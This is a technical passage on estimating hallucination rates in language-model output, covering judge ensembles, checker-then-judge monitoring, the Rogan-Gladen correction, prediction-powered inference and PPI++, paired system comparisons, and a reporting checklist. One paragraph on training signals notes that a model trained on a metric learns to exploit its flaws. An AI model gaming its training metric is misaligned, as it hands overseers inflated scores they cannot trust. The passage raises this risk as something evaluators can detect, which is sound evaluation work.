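On two of the five datasets, Begin CMU and Begin TC, the ensemble was useless because it flagged all but one of the replies. On HaluEval's dialogues, it did worse than guessing. One possible explanation is that a factor pointed the wrong way.

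Simple votes between judges also give mixed results. With FaithJudge's prompts, a vote between o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick beat o3-mini-high alone on three of four datasets, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and lost on the fourth by 1.6. Since a vote between three models requires three times as many calls, a team should first check on labelled items that the models make different errors. With enough labels, the team can also weight each model's vote to best predict human verdicts.

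### Which metric for which use

For ranking models, a strong language-model judge that scores whole responses is a good default, preferably from a developer whose models are not in the comparison. Labelled examples are worth collecting if the same sources will be used for years. The team should keep the judge's version and prompt fixed, and rescore all the old responses if either changes. A trained checker with public weights is easier to keep fixed, but its biases towards particular writing styles can still distort a ranking.

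**Live monitoring.** When each answer has a source, a cheap trained checker can screen every answer and a language-model judge can review the ones it flags. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day, 5% of them hallucinated. The checker flags 80% of the hallucinated answers and 10% of the others. Of the answers it receives, the judge flags 90% of the hallucinated ones and 10% of the others.

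| | Checker alone | Checker, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Sound answers flagged | 9,500 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 79% |
| Calls to the judge | 0 | 13,500 |

The judge checks about a seventh of the answers and removes most of the false alarms, but the overall hit rate falls from 80% to 72%. The real benefit will be smaller if both metrics make mistakes on the same answers. The judge can't catch errors in answers that the checker passed, so people should regularly read a random sample of those. A service without sources has to search for evidence or use a detector based on the model's uncertainty.

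**Training signal.** A model trained to score well on a metric will learn to exploit the metric's flaws. This makes it risky to train with checkers that reward empty phrases or pipelines that give credit for obvious claims. A language-model judge is less easily fooled by filler, but one that accepts true statements without support could teach a model to add facts from memory. Pipelines have the advantage that they show which claim was wrong. The trained model should be evaluated with a different kind of metric and a human-labelled sample, because a rising score on the training metric may only mean that the model has learned to exploit it.

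**Specialist domains.** Agreement between general-purpose judges is weak evidence that they are right in fields where they may all lack the same knowledge. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to look for hallucinations in answers about satellite and aerial images. It compared each judge with the other two, but only where those two agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.86, Qwen3-max 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro only 0.57.

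A language-model judge has a better basis for scoring when it is given an expert's reference answer. For law and medicine, *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues) extracts criteria from the requirements of an expert answer, then scores accuracy and coverage separately. Experts should also label a sample from the setting where the metric will be used before anyone relies on it.

A simple program can sometimes do better than any of these metrics. In *Refusing the Impossible*, most disagreements between the judge and people concerned answers that named a real software package but invented one of its functions. A program that looks up the function in the package's documentation would settle many of those cases without a judge.

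## Correcting for a metric's errors and reporting the result

With a few hundred human labels, a team can measure how often a metric misses hallucinations and how often it raises false alarms, then correct the hallucination rate it reports. The best-known correction needs more labels than one might expect, and when hallucinations are rare, it can be less precise than estimating the rate from the human labels alone.

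### The adjustment formula

Let p be the true hallucination rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. The metric flags a share h of the hallucinated answers and a share f of the others, so:

flagged rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example, the metric flagged 17% of 1,000 answers, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language-model judges. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence from an imperfect screening test.

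The flagged rate is too high when hallucinations are rare and too low when they are common. The two errors cancel only when the true rate is f/(f + 1 − h), which is one third for this metric. The flagged rate also understates differences between systems. True rates of 10% and 20% become flagged rates of 17% and 24%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate is 0.13, the same 17% flagged means a true hallucination rate of (0.17 − 0.13)/(0.80 − 0.13) = 6%. If a small sample puts the estimated false alarm rate above 0.17, the formula gives a negative hallucination rate. The problem is worse for very rare errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule and the metric has a hit rate of 0.9. A false alarm rate of 0.1% then makes the measured rate 90% too high.

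### How many labels the formula needs

A random sample of 200 answers at 10% prevalence contains about 20 hallucinated ones. The 95% margin of error on a hit rate of 0.8 is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 0.18, so the true hit rate could be from 0.62 to 0.98. The false alarm rate is based on the other 180 answers, and its margin is only 0.04.

The smaller margin does more damage. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the terms used here is approximately:

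variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p²h(1 − h)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (h − f)²

Here q is the flagged rate among n scored answers, m₁ is the number of labelled answers that are hallucinated, and m₀ is the number that are sound. An error in the hit rate affects only the tenth of answers that are hallucinated, while an error in the false alarm rate affects the nine tenths that are sound. With 1,000 scored answers and another 200 labelled ones, uncertainty about the false alarm rate accounts for 65% of the variance, and uncertainty about the hit rate for only 13%.

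The margin of error on the corrected rate is 7.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from 3% to 17%. Labeling more hallucinated answers, for a split of 100 hallucinated and 100 sound, would measure the hit rate better but widen the margin to 8.3 points, because it would leave fewer labels for measuring the false alarm rate.

A team that ignored the metric and counted the hallucinated answers among its 200 labelled ones would have a margin of only 4.2 points. The formula's margin would still be 6.2 points even if the metric scored an unlimited number of answers. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the formula does better than the labels alone. To meet it, a metric that judges hallucinated and sound answers equally well must be right about 85% of the time when 50% of answers are hallucinated, and about 93% of the time when 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena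 met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model. The formula needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 of the 56 pairs, and for none on a similar test with images. Even an accurate judge could increase the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. These questions test correctness rather than hallucination in free text, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

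The correction is still much better than reporting the raw rate as if it were exact. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. But the corrected intervals can be large. For six models on Chatbot Arena, they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### A test on real summaries and answers

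Godbole and Jia tested the formula with Bespoke-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth, each with output from six systems. They measured the metric's error rates on one system's labelled claims, used those rates to correct the estimates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn.

They also tried two ways of moving the cut-off. The first made the flagged rate match the human-labelled rate on the calibration system ("zero bias"), and the second maximized balanced accuracy. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and human-labelled error rates of the remaining systems, in percentage points.

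| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Adjustment formula | Cut-off for zero bias | Cut-off for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. On CNN/DM, the increase in error came from calibrating on the two systems with the lowest rates of unsupported claims. Calibrating on GPT-3.5-turbo, with 0.8% of claims unsupported, gave an average error of 65.6 points, and calibrating on GPT-4, with 1.9%, gave 18.2. For the other four systems, 4.8% to 13.5% of claims were unsupported, and calibrating on any of them gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 to 4.2 without correction.

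Godbole and Jia attribute this to the small number of unsupported claims in the best system's output. The metric's hit rate was 63% over the whole CNN/DM part, but their published errors imply a measured hit rate of about 17% on GPT-3.5-turbo, which would fit one unsupported claim caught out of six. Dividing by such a small number pushed the estimate for another system to 100%, when its true error rate was 13.5%.

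The metric's false alarm rate also differed between systems, so too few unsupported claims can't be the whole explanation. Bespoke-7B flagged 2.1% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims, so its false alarm rate for that system was at most about 2%. For the largest Llama 2 model, it flagged 10.9% of claims when 4.8% were unsupported, so its false alarm rate was at least 6%. More labels for GPT-3.5-turbo would not have revealed this difference. Choosing a weaker system for calibration doesn't always help either. On Yelp, 21.7% of Mistral-7B's claims were unsupported, yet calibrating on it gave an average error of 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.8 without correction.

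Tuning for zero bias worked better because it involves no division. It sets the cut-off so that misses and false alarms cancel on the calibration system, and they will roughly cancel on other systems with similar error rates. But if the hit rate at that cut-off is 0.5 and the false alarm rate is 0.026, the metric gives the correct figure when the true rate is 5% but gives 9.7% when the true rate is 15%. The method also requires a metric that outputs a numeric score rather than a label.

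Balanced accuracy is the wrong target when nearly all the claims are sound, because it gives both error rates equal weight. A cut-off with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 has a higher balanced accuracy than the one in the last paragraph (0.85 against 0.74), but it would turn a true hallucination rate of 5% into a measured rate of 13.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many automatic scores with a few human labels without estimating the hit rate or the false alarm rate. People label a random sample of the output, and the metric scores both the sample and the remaining answers. The estimate is:

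rate = flagged rate on the unlabelled answers − (flagged rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

The part in brackets is the metric's average error on the sample. Suppose the metric flags 17% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. In a separate sample of 200, people find 24 hallucinated answers (12%) and the metric flags 37 (18.5%). The metric overstates the rate on the sample by 6.5 points, so the estimate is 17 − 6.5 = 10.5%. This is lower than the 12% from the labels alone because the metric flagged a slightly higher share of the sample than of the unlabelled answers, which suggests that the sample also contained a slightly higher share of hallucinated answers.

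The method makes no assumptions about the metric's accuracy, and it works with numeric scores as well as labels. For m labelled and n unlabelled answers, the 95% interval is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (score − label)/m + variance of score/n)

If the metric is poor, this interval can be wider than the one from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the metric:

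rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (flagged rate on the unlabelled answers − flagged rate on the sample)

When λ = 0, this is the count of human labels, and when λ = 1, it is the original prediction-powered estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the adjustment formula corresponds to λ = 1/(h − f). The four methods can therefore be compared directly. The table again uses a true rate of 10%, a hit rate of 0.8, a false alarm rate of 0.1 and 200 labels.

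| Method | λ with 1,000 unlabelled answers | Margin with 1,000 unlabelled answers | Margin with an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.37 | ±3.6 | ±3.4 |
| Original prediction-powered estimate | 1 | ±5.1 | ±4.5 |
| Adjustment formula | 1.43 | ±7.0 | ±6.2 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the original prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than the adjustment formula. It also shows that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels from a random sample.

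Even so, the metric adds little here. With 1,000 unlabelled answers, PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as about 270, and more unlabelled answers could raise that to about 291 at most. The largest possible saving in labels is the square of the correlation between the metric and the labels, which is 0.56² = 31% in this example. A metric would need a correlation of 0.71 to halve the number of labels needed. In practice, λ also has to be estimated from the data, which adds some error when there are few labels.

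Better sampling can also reduce error. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error was 4.56 points when they checked equal numbers from each group, but 2.46 when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8. Evaluators could group answers by a hallucination metric's score in the same way.

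The adjustment formula has one advantage in that it can reuse old labels when the hallucination rate has changed. Suppose the labels come from a model that hallucinated in 10% of its answers, and a new model hallucinates in 30%. If the metric has the same error rates on both, it will flag 31% of the new model's answers.

| Method | Estimate for the new model (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|
| Old labels alone | 10% |
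| PPI++ with λ = 0.37 | 15% |
| Original prediction-powered estimate | 24% |
| Adjustment formula | 30% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and therefore favour the formula. But the argument depends on stable error rates, and the RAGTruth results show how much these can differ between systems. It is safer to label a random sample from the new model and use PPI++, keeping the formula for cases where new labels are impossible.

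### Comparing two systems

Correcting two systems' flagged rates with the same error rates can make a wrong ranking look more certain. The correction subtracts one number from both rates and divides both results by another, so it widens the gap between them but never reverses it.

In the earlier example, system A copies its source's wording. The metric's hit rate is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and its false alarm rate is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. Pooling the labels from both systems gives a hit rate of 0.73 and a false alarm rate of 0.03.

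| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
| Flagged rate | 13% | 18% | −5 |
| Corrected with the pooled error rates | 14% | 21% | −7 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 20% | 15% | +5 |

Fiedler found a real case of this on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's.

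| Method | Gemma's lead in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjustment formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjustment formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much more extreme, with an interval far from the true value. Separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

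Calculating the hit rate minus the false alarm rate for each system, as Fiedler recommends, would have given a warning. The corrections become unstable when this difference is small, and sharing error rates is unsafe when it varies between systems. It was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. However, a shared correction can be wrong even when the systems pass this check. On the mathematics questions, the two values were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were almost exactly level.

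The most direct approach is to estimate the difference itself. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, do this for machine translation, with both systems working on the same inputs. For hallucination, it would work like this:

1. Give both systems the same questions, and have people label both answers to a random sample of them.
2. For each question in the sample, subtract B's human label from A's, and do the same with the metric's scores.
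3. Calculate the metric's average difference on the remaining questions.
4. Combine the results with the PPI++ formula, using differences instead of rates.

Suppose people find 5 points more hallucination in A's answers on the sample. By the metric, A's rate is 4.5 points lower on the sample and 5 points lower on the other questions. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (−5 + 4.5) = 4.75 points more hallucination for A. The metric is wrong about which system is better, but this does little harm because the estimate uses only the difference between the metric's two results.

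The share of labels that a metric saves is again roughly a squared correlation, this time between the human and metric differences. Gao and colleagues propose using this squared correlation to choose between metrics. A metric with a value of 0.4 would save about 40% of the labels.

Comparing two systems still takes many labels. If systems A and B hallucinate independently at rates of 20% and 15%, labelling both answers to 200 questions estimates the 5-point difference with a margin of error of 7.4 points. Without a metric, reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 440 questions. Pairing the answers by question narrows the margin if both systems tend to fail on the same questions. The interval should also treat each question as one unit, because claims from the same answer are not independent evidence.

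### What to report

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting results from language-model judges. The list below adapts it to hallucination metrics and adds items for the problems raised in earlier sections.

1. **Definition.** Say whether the standard is the source or the world, how refusals and true additions count, and whether the rate is per claim or per answer.
2. **Metric and version.** Give the exact model, and for a pipeline, the model used at each step. Say how the metric splits long documents.
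3. **Prompt.** Publish the judge's full prompt, including any labelled examples.
4. **Cut-off.** Give the number and say how it was chosen. If labelled data were used to choose it, test the metric on other data.
5. **Prevalence.** Report the hallucination rate that people found, the number of answers they labelled and how those answers were sampled.
6. **Both error rates.** Give the counts behind the hit rate and the false alarm rate, since "16 of 20" is more informative than "80%".
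7. **Estimate and interval.** Report the raw flagged rate next to the corrected one, and name the method of correction. The interval should cover uncertainty from the labels as well as from the scored answers.
8. **A second metric of another kind.** For a judge, this could be a trained checker. Report its result even if it disagrees.
9. **Human checks on each system.** Label a random sample from every system in the comparison, and give the error rates separately for each.

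If the metric barely distinguishes hallucinated answers from sound ones, or distinguishes them much better for one system than for another, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

For the example with 24 hallucinated answers in the sample, the main result could read: "The metric flagged 17.0% of 1,000 answers. People labelled 200 other answers, chosen at random, and found 24 hallucinated. The metric caught 19 of these and wrongly flagged 18 of the remaining 176. Combining the scores and labels with PPI++ gives an estimated hallucination rate of 11.4% (95% interval 7.6% to 15.2%)."
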